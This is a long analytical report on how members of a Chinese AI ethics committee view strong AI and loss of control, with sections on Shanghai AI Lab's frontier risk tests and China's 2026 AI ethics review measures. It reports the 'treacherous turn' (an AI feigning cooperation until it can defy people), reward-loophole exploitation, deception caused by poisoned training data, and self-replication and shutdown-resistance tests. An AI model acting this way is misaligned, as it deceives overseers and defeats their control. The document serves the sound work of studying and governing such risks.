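Huang chairs BAAI, the institute that released the Beijing AI Principles. He wrote about machines more intelligent than people well before the committee existed. Logogram reports that in a 2015 article on a "superbrain", he saw no fundamental obstacle to building one. He argued that electronic parts can outperform neurons, and that machines can work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and help them overcome their physical limits. But he admitted that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils", and that he might be too optimistic.

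In 2018, Zhou Zhihua, another Chinese AI researcher, argued in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that recent progress had come from weak AI, which handles particular tasks, and advised against actively pursuing strong AI because of its dangers. Huang replied in the next issue that people could not confine themselves to weak AI, because nobody can stop the evolution of intelligence and because great scientific questions, such as how the brain produces consciousness, remain unanswered. Liu Yuqing and colleagues, including Huang, summarised both positions three years later.

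In his reply, Huang argues against abstaining but doesn't answer Zhou's worry about safety. Even if someone will eventually build strong AI, a researcher can still decline to help, or try to delay it until the safety work is further along. Huang later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, which makes sense only if people can at least slow development.

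His 2020 survey of AI ethics in China, written with Wu Wenjun and Gong Ke, is mostly about the more immediate questions of privacy, fairness, transparency and resistance to attack. Wu and colleagues mention AGI only in passing, when discussing research on teaching machines human moral preferences, but they note that an AI could exploit loopholes in the reward that guides its training and so escape moral rules its designers thought they had built in.

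### The 2021 paper on strong AI

Huang and six colleagues discussed the subject at length in a 2021 paper. The last author was Gao Wen, who had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a project on AI strategy. The English title refers to "security risks", but the Chinese word is again *anquan*, and the paper covers accidents and loss of control as much as attacks.

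Liu Yuqing and colleagues define strong AI, which they equate with AGI, as one system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour. Weak AI needs a new system for each kind. They identify three sources of danger:

- **Models that nobody can explain.** If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate its accuracy from statistics but cannot see which symptoms it used. Nor can they rule out that some hidden disturbance changed the result.
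- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket launch failed because a number was too long for the hardware to store. Hackers could also attack an AGI that the whole economy depended on.
- **Autonomous consciousness that nobody can control.** People may control the first version of a system. But if it can design the rules of its own development, it may improve itself repeatedly until it is far beyond human understanding.

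They then assess the danger by a system's abilities, motives and behaviour. They place the critical point for abilities at the stage when computers can design intelligent systems themselves and take over that work from people. For motives, they borrow the "treacherous turn" (背叛转折) from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In their account, an AI is no threat while it is weak and people can control it, but once it surpasses people in every respect and has a human-like consciousness, people can no longer be sure that it will obey. Bostrom's version does not require consciousness, because a system that merely plans ahead has reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to succeed without permission.

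The treacherous turn also undermines ordinary safety testing. The researchers compare the AI to an agent acting on an employer's behalf, except that the AI can devise its own strategies. Good behaviour in early tests is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour later.

This is the closest Huang's work comes to answering whether people can control an AI stronger than themselves. People can control it at the start but have no assurance that they can afterwards, so whatever makes it safe has to be in place before it overtakes them.

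### The countermeasures and their weak points

The paper describes two sets of technical countermeasures, one for research and one for use. The researchers acknowledge a serious difficulty with most of them.

| Stage | Countermeasure | Difficulty they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Explain how models work, with help from neuroscience and mathematics | No generally accepted theory of deep learning exists |
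| Research | Set explicit rules for each action, watch what the system does and interrupt it if necessary | People can hardly restrict the reasoning behind the actions |
| Research | Standardise designs, training methods, data and safety requirements | Standards have to fit many complex environments |
| Use | Prevent misuse, design errors and faulty outside components | New methods of forgery make detection harder |
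| Use | Choose the system's motives before it becomes too powerful | Rules and goals are hard to state precisely |
| Use | Give the system human values | Human values are the product of a very long evolution |

They also recommend international cooperation and training more specialists, and observe that Chinese researchers and companies have given little attention to AGI safety.

The part on motives follows Bostrom closely. Designers could give a system direct rules or goals, but a rule against harming people leaves "harm" and "people" undefined, and an AI with the goal of keeping people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. Designers could also limit the system's ambitions, or start with an agent that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, although its motives might change in the process. Or they could give it a procedure for working out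 the right standards for itself.

Logogram finds much of this reasonable but criticises the paper as meandering and at times confused. For example, it presents evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the best, as a feasible way to give a machine human values. Soon afterwards it describes imitating human evolution as extremely difficult and possible only by simulating a whole brain.

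The treatment of consciousness is even more puzzling in Chinese than in the translation Logogram quotes. The researchers blame one of the three dangers on "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识). Later, under the heading of making models easier to explain, they use the same four characters when they recommend exploring how AGI could "produce autonomous consciousness" as people do. They may mean flexible learning in one place and independent goals in the other, but they do not distinguish the two meanings.

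Their conclusion is much stronger than most of their analysis. They conclude that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, in which each system designs a better one, the result by default will be certain disaster. They want people to design a controlled explosion, with starting conditions that keep the results acceptable, rather than avoid one. Xue, by contrast, said in 2026 that AI must not reach the stage of improving itself without engineers. Huang signed the Beijing red lines of 2024, which included a ban on autonomous self-improvement, so he may have become more cautious, or he may think that a controlled process would not count as autonomous.

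The Wire China, in a guide to leading figures in Chinese AI, calls the paper influential and credits it to Gao, but does not name anyone the paper influenced. Gao's lecture to the Politburo came about three years before the paper, so the lecture is not evidence that the leaders heard these arguments from him.

### Sharper spears and stronger shields

Huang has since divided the risks of AI into sudden ones, like the first atomic bomb, which alerted everyone at once, and gradual ones, like pollution from chemical fertiliser, which built up unnoticed. He counts the flood of poor-quality text from language models as a gradual risk. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, only much faster, and wondered what would be left for people. His timeline is far longer than the two or three years in the forecasts that Xue has criticised.

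In an interview in mid-2025, Huang gave no sign of regretting that he signed the pause letter. He claimed that the letter was the reason GPT-5 had not yet come out, which Logogram considers implausible because OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. But he no longer recommended slowing down, saying that if a spear is very sharp, people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt the spear.

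This is good advice for dealing with people who misuse AI. A bank, for example, can use AI to find flaws in its software before criminals do. The advice is less convincing for the danger described in the 2021 paper, where the AI has motives of its own and may be stronger than any defense people can build. Developers could use AI to build the defense too, but then they would have to trust that AI.

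Huang has also said that people should put as much into dealing with the risks as into development, though he doubted that they would. According to Logogram, BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Huang still has high hopes for AGI, which he has described as a future guardian of human civilisation that could help people deal with climate change and expand into space.

### Where the two disagree

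Zeng and Huang differ most on what to do before anyone has solved the safety problem. Both signed the 2023 pause letter. Since then Zeng has backed a prohibition on superintelligence with no fixed end, while Huang has argued for faster work on defences. Zeng's position is stronger if the first failure could leave nobody able to improve those defences. Huang can reply that a prohibition needs the agreement of every capable country and company, and that defences are useful even without that agreement.

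They also differ on what would make a machine safe. Zeng considers a sense of self the foundation of morality in AI, whereas Huang and his co-authors regard a machine's autonomous consciousness as a danger, except in one confusing recommendation. The 2021 paper looks to better theory for a formal guarantee of AGI's safety, but Zeng now considers such a guarantee impossible. It also discusses how to load human values into a machine, while Zeng thinks those values have to improve first, or at least along with the machine.

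Pekingnology quotes Fox News as saying that Sanders was attracting scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". The word "officials" is misleading because Zeng is a scientist on an advisory body. The criticism also does not address his reasons for fearing superintelligence.

### Beyond the committee's wording

In 2019 the committee asked for research on the "potential risks" of future higher-level AI. Zeng and Huang name the systems they mean, describe how people could lose control of them, and mention outcomes as bad as human extinction. Unlike the committee, Zeng also concludes that developers should not build a superintelligence yet.

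The 2021 paper appeared in an engineering journal's third issue of that year. The Ethical Norms, which do not mention strong AI, followed in September. The members almost certainly knew about the subject, so the omission was more likely a choice about what belonged in an official text.

The committee's norms gave people the right to suspend an AI system at any time, while in their theory Zeng and his co-authors would protect the existence of a future superintelligence and expect it to claim rights of its own. The two ideas could be compatible, since a temporary suspension need not destroy the system. But if the superintelligence objected, someone would have to decide whose right came first. Zeng's demand in Beijing that people keep effective control of all AI systems suggests that, for now, he would side with the people.

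## Zhou Bowen, Yin Qi, Gao Qiqi and Li Renhan on advanced AI and control

Zhou Bowen worked for the online retailer JD.com when he joined the committee in 2019. He now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. He and his colleagues have based a diagram, a set of danger thresholds and two rounds of tests on their views on control. Gao Qiqi has signed two international warnings about loss of control, but Yin Qi and Li Renhan signed neither.

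### Zhou's route to AI safety

Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States before he led AI at JD.com. He has said that he began thinking about AGI in 2016, but he started discussing safety publicly only later, according to Logogram. He often complains that safety work lags behind capability work. He wants developers to move from making AI safe to making safe AI, which means building safety in from the start instead of repairing a finished model.

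His main project of this kind is SafeWork. Its key paper describes SafeWork-R1, a model that first learns from examples of step-by-step reasoning and is then trained with rewards for answers that a computer can check. Logogram sees no obvious difference between this and the usual way of training a leading language model, so the project falls short of the slogan. But Logogram counts the laboratory's tests for dangerous abilities among the best in China.

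Zhou also works with Xue Lan outside the committee. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international agenda for safety research, lists both men on its steering committee (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Both also spoke at a forum in Shanghai that summer whose subjects included open models and self-improving AI, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

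### The AI-45° Law

Zhou's best-known idea is the AI-45° Law, which holds that AI safety and capability should ideally improve at the same rate. He introduced it in a 2024 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode on Chinese AI safety. That December, he and three colleagues published a fuller version in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). It is a recommendation, not a scientific law, and the researchers think actual development is far from following it.

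Their diagram plots capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Balanced development follows a 45-degree diagonal. A system below the diagonal is more capable than it is safe, a condition they call "crippled AI". The red lines, meaning catastrophic and irreversible outcomes, are in the far lower right, where a very capable system has little protection. A yellow line serves as an earlier warning. Models need only basic tests until they reach it and stricter ones after that. The researchers allow some departure from the diagonal but do not say how much.

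They took their red lines from the Beijing statement of March 2024. Zhou had not signed that statement, but he built on it nine months later, so we can't infer his opinion of it from his missing signature.

### What would measure either axis?

Yang and colleagues give no unit for capability or safety, so the angle has no fixed meaning. If a new model scores 20 points higher than the old one on both a capability scale and a safety scale, the line between them rises at 45 degrees. If the testers count capability in half-points instead, the capability gain becomes 40 and the angle falls to about 27 degrees, although neither model has changed.

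It is also unclear whether the law concerns the rate of progress or the level reached. A model that scores 60 on capability and 40 on safety could gain 20 points on each and meet a requirement for equal rates, but it would still be 20 points below the diagonal. To reach the diagonal, a field that starts out behind on safety has to improve safety faster than capability until it catches up.

Even capability alone is hard to reduce to one number. In the laboratory's 2025 tests, Alibaba's QwQ-32b and OpenAI's o4-mini both scored 98.2 on a common programming test. On GAIA, which tests how well a model performs tasks as an agent, QwQ-32b scored 8.5 and o4-mini scored 61.2. The two models would be at the same point on the horizontal axis or far apart, depending on the test used.

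Safety is even harder to measure, because a higher score is not always better. A model that refuses every question about chemistry is safe in one sense but useless to a chemistry teacher. One could instead measure safety by the harm that remains. If a more capable model can do twice as much damage when it fails, it has to fail half as often to keep the expected harm the same. That would give "same rate" a definite meaning for fraud or faulty medical advice. It works less well for an irreversible loss of control, because there is no record of past failures from which to estimate the odds.

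Concordia AI has come closest to drawing the chart with real data. Its website plots capability scores against safety scores for 47 leading models in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The Cognitive Revolution reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both axes and that Chinese models are visibly below the diagonal. Most of the American advantage disappears without those two companies.

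The website also shows why safety should be measured on more than one axis. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. An average of the two could rise steadily despite the lack of progress on loss of control, the danger that most concerns Xue. The AI-45° Law is useful as a slogan for moving money and staff into safety research, as Zhou has done at his laboratory, but a company cannot use it to determine whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

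### Three layers of safety methods

For practical guidance, Yang and colleagues sort safety methods into three layers, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Pearl distinguished noticing a pattern, predicting what an action will change, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. A chatbot that gives medical advice can illustrate the layers:

- **Approximate alignment.** The chatbot learns from many examples of good answers, and its developers remove the influence of private or false data. It picks up the pattern of acceptable advice.
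- **Intervenable.** People can follow the chatbot's reasoning, step in and change it. This layer includes training on human feedback and research into what individual parts of a model do.
- **Reflectable.** The chatbot examines its own decision, for example by asking what would have happened to the patient if it had recommended another drug, and corrects itself.

The researchers then define five levels of trustworthiness. A system should first perceive accurately, then reason, make decisions, act autonomously and finally cooperate with people and other systems. Higher levels depend more on the reflectable layer. In December 2024 they placed most language models on the lowest level and OpenAI's o1-preview on the second.

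The intervenable layer is the closest to the committee's texts. The researchers want operators to be able to monitor and modify a system's reasoning in real time, which is more specific than the demand for "human control" in the 2021 Ethical Norms. The reflectable layer instead relies on the system's own judgement. Careful reflection might make a system with the wrong goals better at pursuing them.

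Logogram also questions how the researchers sorted the methods. They put machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen data, in the bottom layer and training on human feedback in the middle one, although both often adjust a finished model in similar ways. Some entries, such as supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, are research goals and not yet tools that a company can use. Logogram concludes that the framework identifies promising areas but is not a detailed plan for safe AGI.

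### From one diagonal to separate thresholds

In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is much closer to something a developer could follow. It replaces the single diagonal with separate thresholds for each danger. It keeps the red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and the yellow lines, which mark concrete scenarios that could lead to them.

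Testers judge a model's risk by considering together where it will operate, where the threat would come from, and what it can do. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus poses less risk on a locked hospital network than in a public app.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the report on the first round of tests, ties a response to each of three zones:

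- **Green:** the developer may release the model routinely but should keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

Unlike the committee's texts, the framework specifies which finding should trigger which action, but it is also voluntary. The laboratory can place a company's model in the red zone but cannot make the company stop.

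The laboratory and Concordia AI released version 2.0 in July 2026. It sets out six stages for developers: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and governing the whole process. Its red lines cover areas including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

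That companion document, which Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, addresses a gap in version 2.0. Many of the safeguards depend on the developer being able to restrict access to a model, monitor its use and withdraw it. A developer can do none of these after releasing an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Users can also remove the safety training, sometimes by accident when they adapt the model to a harmless task. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower warning thresholds for such models, so that developers act sooner.

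The problem affects most of the models the laboratory has tested, since 20 of the 31 in its two rounds were open to download. A developer can "suspend release" of such a model only before it is published. The committee's right to suspend an AI system at any time is limited in the same way, because nobody can switch off every copy of an open model, even if a hospital can switch off its own.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the companion because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. This is reasonable for a document about the additional risk of openness, but a developer who used only the companion would miss the danger. The red lines on loss of control are in version 2.0.

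### What the tests found

The first round, in July 2025, covered 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers in seven areas. No model crossed a red line. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues including Zhou, updated five of the areas with 13 newer models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight Chinese models.

| Risk area | July 2025, 18 models | February 2026, 13 newer models |
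|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None over the yellow line | Agents solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow zone not ruled out for most | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone | Reasoning models much more persuasive than earlier ones |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Flaws in 1–5% of the training data were enough to cause wider dishonesty |
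| Uncontrolled AI research | None over the yellow line | Safety reminders gave only superficial protection against harmful habits |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test in which agents face repeated threats of termination |
| Collusion between systems | No zone assigned | No update |

In a set of 10,000 training examples, 100 to 500 bad ones (1 to 5 percent) can make a model dishonest about subjects those examples did not cover, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. A company that buys data or collects it from users could easily let that many through. Removing some of the bad examples helped only slightly, so the researchers recommend keeping them to a minimum.

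The work on persuasion was more encouraging. Liu and colleagues measured how far one language model could shift another's stated opinions, then trained models to resist. In the best case, the training reduced the shift by 62.36 percent without making the models less capable in general. This result concerns models persuading other models and does not show that people would become harder to manipulate.

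The tests for uncontrolled AI research cover two ways of losing control of AI. In 2025 the testers looked for models that appear to share their developers' goals but secretly pursue others. In 2026 they added agents that pick up unsafe shortcuts as they collect memories and tools while working. Although the category's name suggests the self-improving AI that Xue wants to prevent, neither test measures how much of the work of building a better model an AI could do alone. The good result of 2025 therefore offers little reassurance about self-improvement.

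Liu and colleagues also followed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear sign that the agents became less safe from reading one another's posts.

The tests become outdated quickly. The February researchers reported that agents often succeeded at a hacking task on the first try or not at all, because they could not find and correct their own mistakes. By October Xue was citing software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found by itself. In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The statement that no model had crossed a red line was a finding about 18 models in July 2025, not about AI in late 2026.

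Wang Yingchun, who works at the laboratory and co-authored the AI-45° Law with Zhou, wrote a commentary for the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. China Daily reported in November 2025 that he described a "major leap" in governance, from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

### Yin Qi

As StepFun's chairman, Yin is better placed than most members to put the committee's norms into practice. If one of the company's models resisted being stopped, he would be among the people who had to decide whether to continue.

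Yin's job does not show what he thinks about that possibility. A company's leaders may build language models because they expect AGI or because they want to sell software to carmakers and phone companies. None of the 31 models in the Shanghai tests came from StepFun, so the results do not show how its products compare with others on deception or self-replication. Yin is not among the signatories of the two warnings that Gao signed, but as Zhou's example shows, a missing signature is weak evidence of a person's views.

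### Gao Qiqi

Gao, the committee's political scientist, co-wrote the 2024 paper on extreme risks with Xue and others. They proposed that governments be able to license or halt the development of very capable models. These powers are much stronger than those the committee asked for in 2021, when it gave no agency the power to stop a company from training a model.

He also signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025, which proposed international verification. A government that accepted this proposal would have to let outsiders check some of what its companies do. This is in some tension with China's position, because China has usually insisted on respect for each country's own approach, as the committee did in its seventh principle of 2019. The two positions are compatible if states agree on a few red lines and keep their own rules for everything else.

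Both documents are collective, and they do not show whether Gao expects strong AI or how he thinks it would change the state.

### Li Renhan

Li works on AI law and standards. As a founding member, he shares responsibility for the Governance Principles. The members published them jointly, so it is impossible to tell which parts Li proposed or whether he would have preferred firmer rules. He signed neither of the warnings that Gao backed, and his position on loss of control and AGI is unknown.

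### All seven members on two questions

A member can worry about loss of control without expecting AGI, so the table treats the two questions separately.

| Member | Names loss of control? | Expects AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Yes, as the most concerning kind of risk | Makes no forecast and criticises confident ones |
| Zeng Yi | Yes, with or without superintelligence | Prepares for superintelligence but gives no date |
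| Huang Tiejun | Yes, in the 2021 paper on strong AI | Yes, around 2045 |
| Zhou Bowen | Yes, in co-written papers and his laboratory's tests | Plans for it; gives no date |
| Gao Qiqi | Yes, in two joint documents | Not established |
| Yin Qi | Not established | Not established |
| Li Renhan | Not established | Not established |

Five of the seven have named loss of control as a risk, though Gao has done so only in texts with many authors. Only Huang has given a date for AGI, and Logogram finds that he has kept roughly the same date since 2015. Of the others, Zhou has come closest to giving one. He and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that AI systems "may soon surpass human intelligence", and they presented their three layers as a route to trustworthy AGI.

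Zhou's position on how to respond to the danger falls between Zeng's and Huang's. His law allows capability to rise as long as safety keeps up, so it is more permissive than the ban on superintelligence that Zeng supports. But if safety could not keep up, the law would require developers to slow down, which Huang no longer recommends, and the laboratory's framework would require them to stop at a red line.

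Of the warnings behind the middle column, only Huang's 2021 paper came out before the Ethical Norms; the others date from 2023 or later. The agreement among the five is therefore poor evidence of what the whole committee meant by "higher-level AI" in 2019.

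## From voluntary norms to required ethics reviews

The committee's Ethical Norms of 2021 are voluntary. Since then, the Party and several ministries have made ethics reviews compulsory for some AI research and development. They did this in three steps, and the committee issued none of the texts.

| Date | Text | Issued by | What organisations had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms | The committee | Nothing |
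| March 2022 | Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics | General offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | Set up ethics committees for sensitive work in life science, medicine or AI |
| September 2023 | Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Trial) | MOST and nine other bodies | Review ethically risky projects in any science by a set procedure |
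| March 2026 | Measures for the Ethics Review and Services of AI Science and Technology (Trial) | MIIT and nine other bodies | Follow a version of that procedure adapted to AI |

In the norms, the committee had already asked developers to examine their own work and called for stronger ethics review of data collection and algorithms. It did not specify who should conduct the reviews or what should happen to a project that failed.

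### The 2022 opinions

The opinions of March 2022 cover all of science and technology. MOST published a draft of them in July 2021, two months before the Ethical Norms came out, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The opinions therefore cannot have started from the norms. MOST was responsible for both texts, and its officials probably worked on them at about the same time.

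The ministry had called its draft "Guiding Opinions", and CSET regards the shorter final title as less authoritative. But the final text came from the central offices of the Party and the cabinet, so it had far more authority than anything a single ministry or its advisers could publish.

The opinions set out five principles: advancing human well-being, respecting the right to life, fairness and justice, reasonable control of risks, and openness and transparency. According to China Daily, vice minister Xiangli Bin said that experts in science, ethics and law had developed the principles after extensive research, and that the principles drew on international rules. The experts may have included committee members, but he did not name any.

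The opinions' general requirements include agile governance, which the committee had already made a principle in 2019.

One instruction in the opinions comes close to describing how voluntary ethics norms could become law. Between 2021 and 2025, officials were to study legislation on life sciences, medicine and AI, and to promote the "upgrading of important S&T ethics norms into laws and regulations". The opinions do not identify these norms, so the instruction does not endorse the committee's text.

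The opinions also provide for punishments. Authorities can stop a project, recover its funding, withdraw honours and bar a researcher from government-funded work for a time.

Committee member Zeng Yi welcomed the change. He said in CAS's *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022) that AI badly needed a comprehensive system of ethical review and oversight. He considered it a major point that international projects would also have to pass review in the foreign partners' home countries, so foreign researchers could no longer bring studies to China that were too risky at home.

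### The 2023 measures for all sciences

In September 2023, MOST and nine other bodies issued measures that turned the opinions into a procedure. One of the ten was the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to the accompanying notice, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the measures. They took effect on 1 December 2023.

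The measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, and other work that could endanger health, the environment or public order. Most projects need approval only from an ethics committee. An appendix lists seven especially risky kinds that also need a check by outside experts. Four are biological or medical, such as creating new species and testing invasive brain implants. The other three can involve AI, according to the text in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

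The Ethical Norms contain neither the list nor the expert check. In the journal Chinese Medical Ethics, Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) credit the 2023 measures with introducing both.

### From the 2025 draft to the final text

MIIT and other departments held a public consultation on rules specifically for AI from 7 August to 22 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025). Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, notes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that MOST led the early push for compulsory reviews, but MIIT took the lead on the AI rules. He dates the final regulation to 2025, but that was the year of the draft.

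The final measures are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, but the public learned of them only in early April. State media called them a "trial guideline", for example in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). "Trial" is correct, but "guideline" wrongly suggests that the reviews are optional.

A comparison with the draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), shows several changes:

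| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | Eleven | Ten; the education ministry joined, while the culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out |
| Principles | Included intellectual property and accountability | Drops both and adds privacy and security |
| Ethics committees | For organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | For organisations to which the 2023 rule on committees applies |
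| Risks an applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from the expected application |
| Review criteria | No separate heading for privacy or human well-being | A heading for each |
| Laws for punishing violations | Names only the law on scientific and technological progress | Adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The list of signatories in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) confirms the change in membership. The deadlines and the three kinds of project that need an expert check stayed essentially the same.

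The change to the risk assessment matters most for powerful AI. The draft would have required the developer of a chemistry model to consider that someone might use it to make a poison, whereas the final text requires the developer to assess the model's expected use, which might be drug discovery. Reviewers can still ask about misuse, but the application form no longer requires developers to address it.

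### How a review works

The 2026 measures apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) describes them too broadly as a framework for all AI activities, since a program that sorts holiday photographs would probably need no review. The organisation initially decides whether a review is needed by assessing the risks of its own project.

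It then submits the project to its ethics committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes a full translation, interprets the measures as requiring a committee at every university, institute and company that develops AI. The duty is narrower, because the measures refer back to the 2023 rule, which requires a committee only at organisations doing ethically sensitive research. Other organisations can pay an outside "service centre" to conduct the review.

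An ethics committee has at least seven members, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Some members must come from outside the organisation, and there must be both men and women. At least five members must attend a full review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must approve a decision, so a project needs four votes if only five attend.

The applicant describes the algorithms, data, tests and intended users, assesses the risks and submits an emergency plan. The committee examines human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, traceable responsibility, and privacy. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. The Chinese term for the last option, 修改后再审, means that the committee reviews the project again after the changes, although Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification".

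Two members can conduct a simplified review if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if the applicant has made only minor changes to an approved plan. If either member objects, the project goes to a full meeting.

Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that closely combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
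- algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or influence what society thinks
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

A provincial authority or national ministry organises an expert panel, which has 30 days to respond. Under the 2023 measures, the panel includes at least five leading specialists in the relevant fields as well as experts in ethics and law, and two-thirds of the panellists must agree. Members of the first committee cannot sit on the panel, but that committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

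Approved projects generally undergo another review within 12 months, or within six months if they are on the list. The ethics committee can suspend or end a project if the risks have changed. Geopolitechs compares this to the regulation of medicines. The repeated checks are similar, but in most cases the AI developer's own committee gives the approval. Its members are supposed to work independently, but the developer provides the committee's staff, office and budget.

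The 72-hour emergency procedure speeds up the approval of research during a public emergency, such as a disease outbreak. It is not a deadline for shutting down a dangerous AI system. If the project also needs outside experts, the ethics committee should generally finish its part within 36 hours. The 2023 measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse for lower standards.

### An autonomous medical agent

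Suppose a private company wants to develop an AI agent for intensive care. The agent would monitor each patient's blood pressure and change a drug's dose without waiting for a doctor. Because an error could kill someone, the company has to apply for a review before it starts the project.

The company's ethics committee might ask whether the agent can recognise a loose sensor, whether it works for patients who differ from those in the training data, and whether a nurse can take over the pump. The logs should show why the agent raised a dose, and the company needs a plan for failures. If it wants to test the agent on patients, the 2023 measures also require proper informed consent.

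The agent makes its own decisions where health is at stake, so it most likely belongs to the third kind of project on the list. After the ethics committee gives preliminary approval, the company asks the provincial authority for an expert panel. If both bodies use their full 30 days, their reviews take about two months, and the final decision takes additional time. The company then has 30 days to register the project on a national platform, and the committee should examine it again within six months.

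If the company later wants the agent to choose the drug as well as the dose, it has to report the change in risk. A major change requires a new review by both the ethics committee and outside experts.

If a doctor must approve every dose, the company could argue that the system is no longer "highly autonomous" and avoid the second review. But a doctor responsible for 20 patients might approve almost everything the agent proposes. The measures do not define how much autonomy is "high", and under the 2023 rules the company's own ethics committee decides whether a project is on the list. A company that wants to avoid delay therefore has a reason to describe its agent as an assistant.

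Problems could also arise after the agent goes on sale. The measures regulate research, development and similar activities, so they may not cover a hospital that buys the finished product. The committee's 2021 norms also addressed suppliers and users.

### What came from the committee

The 2026 measures cite the law on scientific and technological progress, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as their basis, but not the Ethical Norms. MIIT's science and technology department also did not cite the Norms in its April 2026 account of the background. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), called the measures an extension of the country's framework for science and technology ethics.

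The wording, however, suggests that the drafters used the committee's norms or took some phrases from the same source:

| Element of the 2026 measures | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|
| The aim of promoting "fairness, justice, harmony, safety" (公平、公正、和谐、安全) | The same four words in the same order in Article 1 of the Ethical Norms |
| The first five principles, from human well-being to openness | Identical wording in the 2023 measures, which follow the 2022 opinions |
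| The principle 保护隐私安全 ("protect privacy and security") | The title of the third basic norm of 2021 |
| The principle 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness") | The title of the fourth basic norm of 2021 |
| Three kinds of project that need outside experts | Three of the seven in the 2023 appendix |
| A check for "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨) | Not in the norms or the 2023 measures |

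Two identical titles and an identical sequence of four words are harder to explain as coincidence than words such as "transparency" and "fairness" would be, since those appear in AI guidelines all over the world. The wording may have come through MOST, which set up the committee and later signed the measures, but MIIT's drafters could also have copied the published norms without consulting any committee members.

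The 2026 measures borrow a title from the committee but omit its provisions that people have the right to decline, leave or suspend an AI service and that AI must always remain under human control. Reviewers instead assess whether a system is robust, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

This is easier to check than "always under human control", because an ethics committee can watch a nurse override the agent. But the patient in intensive care loses some protection. She is probably not the "user" in this sense, and the new measures give her no general right to refuse the agent's decisions once the research is over.

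The review procedure, including its requirements for votes, deadlines, outside experts and repeated checks, came from the 2023 measures, which set general rules on science ethics. The texts support, at most, the claim that the committee supplied some of the vocabulary for an obligation that others designed.

### General and future AI

None of the 37 articles in the 2026 measures mentions AGI, strong AI, superintelligence or the "higher-level AI" of the committee's 2019 principles. The closest provision covers highly autonomous systems, but whether it applies depends on where they make decisions, not on how capable they are. A fairly simple program that controls a chemical plant could qualify, while a much more capable general model might not if its developer didn't intend it for a dangerous setting.

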